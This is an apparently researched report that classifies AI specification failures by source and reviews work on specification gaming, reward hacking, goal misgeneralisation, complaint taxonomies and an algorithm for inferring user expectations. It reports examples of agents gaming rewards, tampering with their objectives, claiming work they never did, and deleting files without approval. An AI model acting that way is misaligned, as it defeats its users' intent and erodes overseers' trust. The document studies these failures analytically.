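# Classifying AI specification failures by their source

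## What specification failures are and how they are usually classified

A specification failure occurs when an AI agent satisfies its stated objective but produces a result that the person who stated it did not intend. That person, the specifier, may be a developer who writes a scoring rule for training or a user who types a one-line instruction to a finished product. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, gives the example of a household robot that may put things in the wrong cabinets and under tables because its objective is to minimise visible clutter.

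Most catalogues sort specification failures by symptom, the unwanted behaviour or result that an observer sees. One can also sort them by source, the reason the stated objective differed from the intended outcome. The specifier may have held a false belief about the agent, held a false belief about the world, left out some context, or later wanted something else. No single paper appears to set out these four sources together. The division draws on separate research on reward design, people's mental models of machines, incomplete instructions and changing preferences.

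### Agents, rewards and specifications

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the designer's program returns after each action. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot learning to put away a mug, which earns positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, a rule that selects the agent's next action based on what it has observed so far.

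The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the chosen action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to the step from state s through action a to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

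In most real tasks, the agent receives observations rather than the state itself. Everitt and Hutter (2018) study this partially observable case in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* and point out that, outside a simulation, the reward also always depends on some observation of the state. For example, a program that uses a camera to judge a cleaning robot's work rewards the robot when the floor looks clean on camera, even if it is still dirty.

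This formalism has no term for what the designer wanted. It takes R as given, and in practice R is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why designers need proxies. The agent may achieve the real goal too rarely to learn from it, as with winning the dungeon game NetHack, or the goal may be hard to define exactly, as with a suitably polite tone of voice.

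The reward is also only one part of what a designer conveys. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want from it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, add the training algorithm. For an agent built on a language model, the specification can reasonably include the written instruction, any standing rules and the agent's permissions. A user who gives an agent write access to a drive has told it something about what it may do there, even if unintentionally.

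### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. They attribute the fault to the specification because the learning algorithm worked correctly. Specification therefore matters more as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one may miss.

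When the objective is a training reward, researchers usually call such behaviour reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that term for training, and uses "deployment-time specification gaming" for cases where a finished model exploits a flaw in its assigned task. Reward hacking in training may often cause the deployment-time behaviour, but the paper measures the latter directly, in eight settings, three of which involve coding.

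Goal misgeneralisation looks similar from outside but works differently. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent's character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

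Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, R, and the reward the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective, R′. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent acts capably in a new environment but scores badly on R because it is in effect optimising a different R′. In their experiment with a coin-collecting game, "go to the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward on the training levels, so training did not favour the first, and the second was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

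Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent mostly collected coins that happened to be in its way, and the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation by whether the feedback is correct. In specification gaming, the feedback is incorrect because it favours behaviour the designer does not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct as far as it goes, but several goals fit it equally well. The paper also separates the ideal objective (what the designers have in mind), the design objective (what they use to build the system) and the revealed objective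 (what best describes the system's behaviour). A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives leads to goal misgeneralisation.

It can be hard to tell which gap a failure comes from. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless that still gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so that "always be informative" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, and they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. Answering it would require knowing what the raters rewarded, which the transcript doesn't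 show.

The boundary also depends on how "specification" is defined. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so in their view a designer who puts every coin at the right-hand end has specified the task badly, even if the reward is faultless. Kenton and colleagues likewise list unspecified behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a form of misspecification. Shah and colleagues use the word only for the scoring function. CoinRun is not a specification failure under the definition given at the outset, because the stated objective was the coin and the agent did not pursue it.

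### One deletion, four explanations

Failures with different sources can have the same symptom, as this invented case shows. A user tells an agent with access to an office server to free up disk space. The agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened for months, deletes it and reports how many gigabytes it recovered. A week later the user needs the files. The server log contains the same commands and result whichever of the following explanations is true.

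The user may have thought that the agent's account had no access to that folder. They knew the files mattered, but saw no need to tell the agent to protect them. This is a mistake about the agent, and *Expectation Alignment* (2024) bases its theory of reward misspecification partly on such mistakes.

Alternatively, the user knew what the agent could reach but thought the folder held only old logs, which is a mistake about the world. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether models can help users whose requests rest on this kind of false belief.

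The user may also have believed nothing false but given the agent an incomplete instruction. Suppose the company requires certain records to stay on the server for seven years. The user knows this rule and would have stated it if asked, but never mentioned it.

Finally, the user may have wanted the files gone, then wanted them back when a new project started. This case fits the definition of a specification failure poorly, because the agent produced the result the user wanted when giving the order. The user's complaint a week later might still read exactly like the complaints in the other three cases.

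Locking the folder would have saved the files in every story, which is one reason engineers often don't need to ask about a failure's source. In the last story, though, the lock would also have blocked something the user wanted. Showing an accurate list of the agent's permissions would have helped the user who was wrong about them, but it would have done little for a user who was wrong about the folder's contents.

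### Classifications by cause and mechanism

Several published schemes look behind the symptom. They differ in what they find there.

Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, name three challenges it poses. The first is reward design. A designer may add rewards for intermediate steps that change which behaviour is optimal, describe the final outcome too loosely, or learn the reward from human judges whom the agent can fool. The second is mistaken assumptions about the domain, such as assuming that a physics simulator has no exploitable bugs. They care more about the assumption than the bug, because a system for managing real traffic could fail in the same way if its designers wrongly assumed that the road network's software was secure. The third is tampering, in which the agent changes the objective itself, whether it is stored in a computer's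 memory or held in a person's mind. Their example is a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

This scheme sorts failures partly by where they arise and partly by the designer's state of mind. "Mistaken assumptions" does name a source, but Krakovna and colleagues add that these assumptions are mostly details that never occurred to the designer, so the category covers both false beliefs and omissions. They also introduce tampering through the assumption that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification, so the three challenges overlap.

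*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, divides reward hacking into two groups according to the repair each needs. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent does something that the scoring rules allow but that defeats their purpose. This generally calls for a new reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable but the environment is too loose, and the agent avoids the challenge through a glitch or an omission. This usually calls for fixing bugs or enforcing constraints that the designers had left implicit. The paper calls the boundary between the groups "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints jointly define a task. Designers can often stop an exploit by changing either the reward or the environment, and their choice of repair is then weak evidence of why the gap existed.

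Kenton and colleagues classify specification failures by the stage of development at which the mistake entered. The mistake may be in the training data, which they take to include the reward signal, since a reward function may contain bugs or omit important details that the designer didn't think of. The training process may also be wrong, even when the data are fine. In their example, a designer wants an agent to disregard the possibility of interruption. The standard algorithm Q-learning converges on a policy that does so, but the closely related SARSA does not, so choosing SARSA by accident misspecifies the task. Finally, the designer may not have settled what the agent should do in situations unlike those of training, often because they never considered which situations would come up. Kenton and colleagues separate causes from symptoms more explicitly than any other scheme here does. They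 discuss deception, manipulation, harmful content and the gaming of objectives in a different part of the paper, as behaviours that can stem from any of these mistakes.

Everitt and Hutter use a more mechanical method. They draw the interaction between agent and environment as a causal graph, with nodes such as the state of the world, the agent's observation, the reward function and the reward signal. For each node, they ask whether the designer could have misspecified the function or its input could be misleading, and whether the agent's actions could change it. For an agent with a preprogrammed reward, the answers fill a small grid. An agent that overwrites its reward variable corrupts the signal, one that sends itself a doctored update corrupts the reward function, and a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived takes advantage of a misspecified observation function.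 Everitt and Hutter later replaced their report with a paper on reward tampering, but the method is easy to reuse.

The report also gives four reasons why a designer's reward function is unlikely to match the designer's preferences. Designers do not fully know what they want. They cannot write down everything they do know, because of bugs and limits on time and computing power. The reward function has access to actions and observations but no direct access to the state of the world. The agent's actions may influence things that the designer never meant them to influence. Some of these reasons concern the designer's knowledge and others concern engineering, but the report does not use them to sort its examples. Its formal measure of misalignment is the expected absolute difference between the human's utility and the agent's utility, given how the agent actually behaves. This measure also leaves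 out the reasons for the mismatch, so it does not distinguish a misinformed designer from a forgetful one.

Another approach classifies failures by how optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal, and disregards the designer almost entirely. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G, can act only on a metric M, and permits only those states of the world in which M reaches a threshold c.

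- In the regressional variant the metric equals the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Choosing states with high M then also chooses states with lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent, both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a state that scores 20 on the metric has an expected goal value of only 10. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. No inexact metric escapes this effect.
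- In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. The regulator's model may have been a simplification that worked only for ordinary values, or the relation may really change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.
- In the causal variant the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. A teacher who alters test scores raises the metric and teaches nobody anything. Building many windmills on the strength of a wind-speed model can change the wind.
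- In the adversarial variant other actors with goals of their own exploit the metric. The (possibly apocryphal) case is colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

An AI agent optimising its designer's metric resembles the cobra breeders in some respects, and Manheim and Garrabrant allow other actors to work through any of the other mechanisms, so one failure may fit two categories. More important for this report, the same mechanism can have different sources. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the causal variant does not require a wrong understanding of the relationships involved, and later that it can come from mistaken or missing causal understanding or from a simple lack of foresight. Both can be true because the variants describe what happens to a statistical relation, which collapses in the same way whatever the regulator believed. *The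 Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) similarly sorts proxies by whether they weight the right considerations wrongly, capture a concept through the wrong quantities or measure too narrow a domain.

The disk case shows how far these schemes separate the four sources. The placements below treat the user's instruction as a reward function, and a few are debatable.

| Scheme | User thought the agent could not reach the folder | User thought it held only logs | User never mentioned the retention rule | User later wanted the files back |
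|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | Mistaken assumption | Mistaken assumption | Reward design | No class |
| Dharna and colleagues | Loose environment | Flawed reward | Either | No class |
| Kenton and colleagues | Data | Data | Data | No class |
| Everitt and Hutter | Misspecified reward function | Misspecified reward function | Misspecified reward function | No class |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Extremal | Extremal | Extremal | No class |

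The last column is empty because these researchers all compare the objective with a fixed goal, which leaves out users who change their minds. Krakovna and colleagues come closest to covering this, but only for the case in which the agent itself causes the change.

### Classification by symptom

Sorting failures by symptom has a large practical advantage because it doesn't require knowing what the specifier was thinking. The most thorough recent example is MANDATE, a taxonomy of complaints about AI agents presented in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) and built from Reddit posts. The study collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 users in eight communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Coding tools dominate the material, and more than half of it came from two communities, r/LocalLLaMA and r/ClaudeAI.

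Mittal and colleagues defined a delegation failure as a case in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out the task. Examples include exceeding the requested scope, taking a consequential step without approval, and claiming to have finished work that the agent never did. They excluded general complaints, service outages and inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. One researcher read posts from each community until 15 described a failure, and the resulting 120 posts yielded a first list of categories. To find missing categories, the team ran a language model over growing samples of the corpus, up to 10% of it, and reviewed every new category the model proposed. They stopped when a round produced nothing new. This added six categories, for a total of 23.

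The categories fall into seven groups:

- misrepresentation, for example reporting actions the agent never took;
- autonomy boundary failure, which covers acting outside the task and also asking permission needlessly;
- social norm violation, such as flattery or unwarranted confidence;
- deceptive optimisation, a single category for agents that pass the check and miss the point;
- adherence failure, where the agent ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan;
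- termination and resource failure, such as running on without progress;
- exposure of information.

Mittal and colleagues then built a classifier on a language model to apply the categories to the whole corpus. To check it, two of the researchers who devised the scheme independently labelled 95 posts by hand, without seeing the classifier's output. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.71 across the labels. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers conventionally call 0.71 substantial. Measured against the labels the two settled on, the classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66, so nearly everything it flagged was a real instance, but it missed about a third of the instances. With 95 posts spread over 23 categories, each category has few cases, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for any one category.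 The two researchers agreed fairly well on what had gone wrong in strangers' posts, but they probably would not have agreed as well on what each user had believed when writing the instruction, since most people do not include that in a complaint.

In MANDATE, the deleted folder would most naturally count as "under-escalation", which means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. That label would fit all four stories, provided the user who changed their mind blamed the agent.

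Symptoms are also well suited to automatic detection. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) groups exploits in coding tasks by pattern for this purpose. *RH-Detect* (2026) merges the labels of many existing datasets into one scheme, with categories such as deception, sycophancy, and interference with files or the running program. This is feasible because the original labels describe behaviour, such as hard-coding an answer, that looks the same in any dataset. A developer can also count how often a model hard-codes answers before and after a change in training.

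Symptoms are not always easy to see. In a survey of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found that respondents considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Someone also has to decide which surprising behaviours are failures. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, the startling and excellent move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Go champion Lee Sedol, and concede that no objective test separates the two kinds of surprise. The difference depends on what the designers wanted. Once a catalogue has a fixed list of unwanted patterns, though, people can apply it without considering the designers' intentions.

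Some recent work does try to identify root causes, but it looks for them almost entirely in the agent's behavior. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and traced 30.7% of the decisive errors to false premises, in which the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. The taxonomy does not record whether the person who wrote the task had also made a false assumption. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) reproduces a list of failure categories for a model that must find the step where a run went wrong, given the full record and the tool calls the agent should have made. The list includes several kinds of agent error, such as misreading a tool's output and misunderstanding the user's intent. Its category for the user's contribution, "Underspecified User Intent", covers information the agent lacked, but no category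 covers false information supplied by the user.

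## How an intention becomes a stated objective, and where it goes wrong

Finding the source of a failure means looking at what the specifier wanted, what they believed, and how they turned this into an objective. *Expectation Alignment*, by Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan, models this process mathematically for reward functions. The paper assumes that people start with expectations about what an agent will do, then choose a reward function that they believe will produce that behavior.

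### From expectations to a reward function

The model contains two versions of the same task, each represented as a domain, the paper's term for a Markov decision process without its reward. A domain's transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and s₀ is the starting state. The agent model, Dᴿ, is the task the agent actually faces, and the human model, Dᴴ, is the task as the specifier believes it to be. The two can differ in their actions, transitions and discount factors. For simplicity, they share their states and starting state, although Mechergui and Sreedharan note that the human model could be coarser, with several of the agent's states combined into one.

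The specifier's wishes form an expectation set, Eᴴ. Each expectation constrains how often the agent visits certain states. This is measured by occupancy frequency, x(s), the expected number of visits to state s under a given policy, with later visits discounted by γ. "Never enter the server room" becomes x(server room) = 0, and "go to the charging dock" becomes x(dock) > 0. A robot that reaches the dock once in a thousand attempts satisfies x(dock) > 0, so a specifier who wants it to arrive reliably needs a higher threshold. Specifiers don't have to think in this notation; it only has to be able to express what they want.

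Specifiers could in principle provide the expectation set itself. Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons why specifiers usually don't. A task may have a huge or infinite number of states, while a reward function may take only a few lines of code. People also don't mention states they think the agent cannot reach. Their example is a robot that jumps onto a table.

The last ingredient is a planning function, Pᴴ. Given a domain and a reward, it returns the policies that the specifier thinks the agent might choose. In the simplest case these are the optimal policies, but a specifier who underestimates the agent would predict something else. Two definitions then follow:

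- A reward R is human-sufficient if every policy that the specifier thinks the agent might choose satisfies every expectation in Eᴴ, judged by the human model.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for R in the agent model violates at least one expectation in Eᴴ, judged by the agent model.

A single bad optimal policy is enough to make a reward misspecified, even if the agent happens to settle on a good one.

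These definitions imply that every misspecified reward results from a mistake. If the human model were accurate and the specifier correctly expected that the agent might choose any optimal policy, both definitions would test the same policies against the same expectations, so a reward that passed one test would pass the other. According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, the specifier may be wrong about what the agent can do or what the task allows, predict the wrong policies, or misjudge whether a policy meets an expectation, which is easy to do when probabilities are involved. They leave out errors in writing the reward down, such as bugs in its code.

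The four sources enter this model at different points, as the case of the deleted folder shows.

| Part of the model | What happens in the disk case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in Dᴴ, and the planning function Pᴴ | The user thinks the agent cannot open the folder | False belief about the agent |
| Transitions in Dᴴ | The user thinks that deleting the folder removes only old logs | False belief about the world |
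| The step from Eᴴ to the stated objective | The user knows the retention rule but never mentions it | Context left out |
| Eᴴ at a later date | The user wants the files back | Preference change |

The mathematics doesn't clearly separate the top two rows. The chance that a robot arm drops a mug depends on both the arm's grip and the mug, but the transition function contains only the resulting probability. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't need to separate the two, because their algorithm treats every difference between the models the same way. But the distinction matters to someone choosing between a clearer list of permissions and a better map of the server.

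The definition of misspecification excludes the other two sources. It covers only rewards that were human-sufficient. If a user knows the retention rule, knows that the agent can open the folder, and would agree on reflection that it might delete the records, their instruction was never human-sufficient. The expectation set used to judge the agent's behaviour is also fixed, so a user who changes their mind has not misspecified anything. The four-part sort therefore splits the model's single kind of error in two and adds two kinds that the model excludes.

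### The two-switch example

Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate their model with an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The agent can do nothing more once it reaches either state. A supervisor wants it to reach the safe state but has confused the switches, believing that A is safe and B is unsafe.

Whether this confusion does any harm depends on what the supervisor rewards.

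| Stated reward | Supervisor's prediction | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing A, 0 for pressing B | Presses A and reaches the safe state | Presses A | Unsafe state |
| 1 for entering the safe state, 0 for entering the unsafe one | Presses A and reaches the safe state | Presses B | Safe state |

The supervisor is equally confused in both rows. In the second row, though, the reward describes the outcome the supervisor cares about, and the agent uses its own accurate model to work out how to achieve it.

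The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 1, is that for some pairs of human and agent models, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified, so no reward suits both. The proof uses the two switches, with rewards r(A) and r(B) for pressing them. The reward looks right to the supervisor only if r(A) ≥ r(B), but it guarantees that the agent reaches the safe state only if r(B) > r(A). No reward can meet both conditions.

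The argument works only if r(A) and r(B) are the only rewards available, but the supervisor can also reward the agent for waiting in an end state. The paper attaches rewards to pairs of states and actions, so this requires the end states to have at least a dummy action such as "wait". The paper's own definitions already require one, because they calculate how often a policy visits a state by adding up the actions the agent takes in it. Without actions, the safe state would have an occupancy frequency of zero under every policy, and the supervisor's expectation could never be met. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step spent waiting in the safe state, pressing the correct switch is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9, and pressing the wrong one is worth 0. The supervisor accepts this reward, and the agent presses B. In their experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan themselves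 attach rewards to states.

The theorem is still true, because other examples support it. Suppose a hospital robot must bring exactly one dose of medicine to a ward. It can go through the pharmacy, where it picks up a dose, or through the laundry, where it picks up nothing. Both routes lead into the same corridor. The designer thinks the corridor goes straight to the ward, but it passes a dispenser that loads a dose onto every robot.

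The designer will accept only a reward that makes the pharmacy route at least as good as the laundry route, but the robot will deliver one dose only if the reward makes the laundry route strictly better. Rewards placed in the corridor, at the dispenser or on the ward can't resolve this conflict. In either model, the robot passes through the same places at the same times after both routes, so those rewards add the same amount to both. Only the difference between the rewards for going through the pharmacy and for going through the laundry can make one route better, and it is the same in both models.

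A common reward is still possible here if the state records how many doses the robot is carrying. The designer can then reward arriving on the ward with exactly one dose, which works under both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly suggest enlarging the state for tasks in which the order of visits matters. Whether a common reward exists therefore depends partly on how much the reward can describe.

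*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a theoretical study of which tasks rewards can capture, contains a similar theorem whose proof reverses the roles of actions and outcomes. The task is to take action 1 in one state and action 2 in another. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In a second environment, these effects are swapped. A reward that depends only on the state can produce the right behaviour in each environment separately, but no single one works in both, because each environment requires a different state to be the more valuable. Rewarding the actions directly would work here because the task is a way of acting, but it fails in the switch example, where the supervisor cares about an outcome.

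It is better to tie the reward as closely as possible to what the designer wants, so that it depends less on the designer's beliefs about how the agent will get there. Designers can't always do this. For example, a supervisor with no sensor in the safe state may have to reward the switch instead.

### Inferring expectations from a stated reward

If the reward cannot be trusted, Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent should look for a policy that meets the specifier's expectations in the agent model, or recognise that there is none. Inverse reward design, by contrast, treats the stated reward as evidence about a single true reward. Because the agent sees only the reward, their Algorithm 1 works backwards from it to the expectations. Their related method in *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) does the same for goals.

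The algorithm assumes that the specifier only wants the agent to reach some states and avoid others, that they expect it to follow an optimal policy, and that the agent knows the human model. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the policies that are optimal for the stated reward in the human model. These are the policies the specifier had in mind.
2. List the states that none of these policies visits. Every state the specifier wants to avoid must be on this avoidance list, or the reward would not have seemed sufficient to them.
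3. List the states that all of these policies visit. By the same reasoning, every state the specifier wants the agent to reach must be on this goal list.
4. Look for a policy in the agent model that stays away from everything on the avoidance list and reaches everything on the goal list.
5. If no such policy exists, ask the specifier about the states that stand in the way. Keep the ones they confirm as firm requirements, drop the others, and repeat step 4.

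Both lists will usually be too long, because the specifier doesn't care about many states. Mechergui and Sreedharan reject the shortcut of reading the wishes directly from the reward, with high values as goals and low values as dangers. They do so because people often put hints about how to do the task into the reward, and may assign no reward to states they consider certain or impossible.

Each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the occupancy frequencies x(s, a) of each state and action. A standard program finds the optimal value V* by maximising Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to a balance condition for every state:

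x(s) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

Here δ(s, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, so the condition makes visits to a state equal the discounted flow into it. The algorithm holds the total reward at V* while testing whether a state belongs on the avoidance list or the goal list. For the avoidance list, it maximizes the frequency of visits to the state. If the maximum is zero, no optimal policy visits the state. For the goal list, it sets the frequency to zero. If the program then has no solution, every optimal policy visits the state.

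In the agent model, the algorithm gives each listed state a penalty variable d ≥ 0, which measures how far a policy departs from the wish, and minimises the sum of the penalties. It then queries the user about any state whose penalty stays above zero. As printed, the condition for goal states is x(s) + d ≥ 0, which always holds because neither quantity can be negative. A working program would need to replace the zero in this condition with a small positive number.

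The algorithm solves the two-switch problem without making any queries. Suppose the supervisor rewards pressing A. In the human model, the optimal policy visits the safe state and never the unsafe one, so the algorithm puts the safe state on the goal list and the unsafe state on the avoidance list. In the agent model, pressing B satisfies both lists, so the agent presses B even though the stated reward for doing so is zero.

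The algorithm does much worse when the user leaves something out. Suppose the user in the disk case has an accurate model and asks for as much free space as possible, but forgets to mention the retention rule. Deleting the records is then part of an optimal policy in the human model. The algorithm infers that the user doesn't mind losing them, so it leaves that state off the avoidance list and never asks about it. This inference depends on the assumption that the user checked the objective against everything they wanted.

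Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes with five random versions per size. In each, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid certain randomly chosen cells, and the human model was wrong about the layout. Depending on the kind of grid world, the human did not know about a moving walkway, had the wrong information about obstacles, thought certain doors were off limits, misplaced puddles and other terrain, or was wrong about which paths in a maze were open. A program with access to the true expectations answered the questions.

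One comparison method, which also asks the user questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The other was a modified version of inverse reward design. Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped its computationally demanding inference step and gave it the two lists, with a high reward for everything on the goal list and a negative one for everything on the avoidance list. The results for the largest grid in each domain follow.

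| Domain | Cells in the grid | Average questions asked by Algorithm 1 | Average time (seconds) | Average expectations violated by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 121 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 121 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 144 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 121 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 81 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The algorithm asked about far fewer cells than the grid contained, but the number varied a lot between random versions. In the largest maze, it asked about 7.5 cells on average, with a spread of 6.3. Modified inverse reward design took less than a second in every case, not counting the time to draw up the lists. Algorithm 1 violated no expectations, which its design guarantees when the human model is correct and the user answers truthfully.

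The comparison is weak evidence against inverse reward design itself. The modified version couldn't ask questions and had to treat every listed state as a real wish, so the results mostly show the value of asking. The experiments also never gave Algorithm 1 a wrong model of the human, and handling a wrong model is the harder problem in practice. An agent that knows exactly what its user believes could often point out the mistake. An appendix relaxes the assumption that people expect optimal behaviour by letting them also expect somewhat worse policies, which makes the lists longer and presumably means more questions.

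Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, replace the single known human model with a set of possible ones. They look for bottlenecks, which are states that every route to the goal must pass through in at least one of these models. A user might want the agent to visit such a state but see no reason to say so. The set of possible models may be infinite, but a finite number of simplified models covers every case, because whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which transitions are possible and not on their exact probabilities. Their method first asks about the bottlenecks that the agent cannot reach, because if the user wants any of these visited, no acceptable policy exists. In three of the four environments, with grids of 64 cells, the method averaged 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about every candidate. In the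 fourth, asking about every candidate also took 3.2. These users were simulated too, and they leave studies with people to future work.

### The source test

A model of how objectives arise is not enough to identify the source of a particular failure. The supervisor who rewards the safe state has a false belief, but no failure results. People who do suffer a failure probably hold several false beliefs that had nothing to do with it. A suspected source passes the source test if correcting it, with everything else fixed, would have prevented the failure.

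For a false belief, we imagine telling the specifier the true fact, letting them restate the objective, and running the same agent in the same world. For omitted context, we imagine that the specifier includes the missing information, and for a changed preference, that they had the later preference from the start. In the first version of the disk case, the user learns that the agent can open the folder, adds an instruction to leave the folder alone, and keeps the files. Telling them what the folder contains would change nothing, because they already know.

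Two restrictions make the test more reliable. First, a correction may change only what the specifier thought, wanted or wrote. Locking the folder does not count, because it changes the server and reveals nothing about the user's reasons. Second, the correction should be as small as possible. If the user is told both that the agent can open the folder and that the records in it are irreplaceable, those are two corrections, and a good result would not show which one mattered.

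Researchers who study failed agent runs use a similar test on the agent's own steps. *DCFA* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several small corrections to a step, and the system reruns everything that follows. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead randomly resamples the agent's step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model judge whether a correct alternative was available and would have rescued the run.

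The source test starts earlier, with the objective itself, and investigators can rerun only the agent's half of it. They can give the same agent a corrected instruction, preferably many times, since agents behave partly at random and one success may be luck. But they have to judge what the specifier would have written with better knowledge. The best evidence is usually what the specifier wrote at the time, such as a design note or a message to a colleague. Explanations given after a failure are less reliable, because people have reasons to remember not knowing something if that would excuse them.

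### Is the false belief about the agent or the world?

A workable way to tell whether a specifier's false belief concerns the world or the agent is to imagine a different agent doing the same task. The belief concerns the world if it would still be false, and the agent if another agent's permissions, skills or habits could make it true. The confusion over the two switches is about the world, since the supervisor would be wrong about the wiring whoever pressed them. Mechergui and Sreedharan, by contrast, group all such errors under beliefs about the agent. The user who thinks the agent cannot open the folder is wrong about the agent, because another account might lack access. In the grid experiments, a person who doesn't know that the walkway exists is wrong about the world, while one who knows about it but thinks the robot can't step onto it is wrong about the agent.

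Failing to predict what an agent will do counts as a false belief about the agent rather than about the world. For example, a designer may know every rule of a simulated game and still fail to foresee the strategy that scores highest. Software bugs can belong to either category, depending on what the designer got wrong. A designer who doesn't know that a simulator has a bug is wrong about the world, while one who knows about the bug but expects the agent never to find it is wrong about the agent.

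The rule gives a less natural answer when the bug is in the reward code. The designer believes the program rewards one thing when it actually rewards another, whichever agent runs on it, so the error would count as a false belief about the world. Coding slips could reasonably be a separate source. The main reason not to separate them is to keep the list of sources short, since they are easy to recognise and people rarely disagree about how to fix them.

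### Is it an omission or a false belief?

People often leave something unsaid because they think it is impossible or bound to happen. Tulli and colleagues give the example of a tourist who asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to walk through the city centre and see certain landmarks, but does not say so because they don't know the city has a metro, and the agent plans a metro trip.

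The source test identifies two sources in this case. The tourist would have asked to stay above ground if they had known about the metro, and the agent would have chosen a different route if the tourist had mentioned the landmarks. Both corrections work because the tourist's false belief led them to leave out the landmarks. The sensible rule is to name the false belief as the source whenever it explains the omission, just as one looks for the earliest mistake when searching for a decisive error. Correcting the belief will also help the tourist word the next request better, while the same problem may recur if they only add the landmarks to this one.

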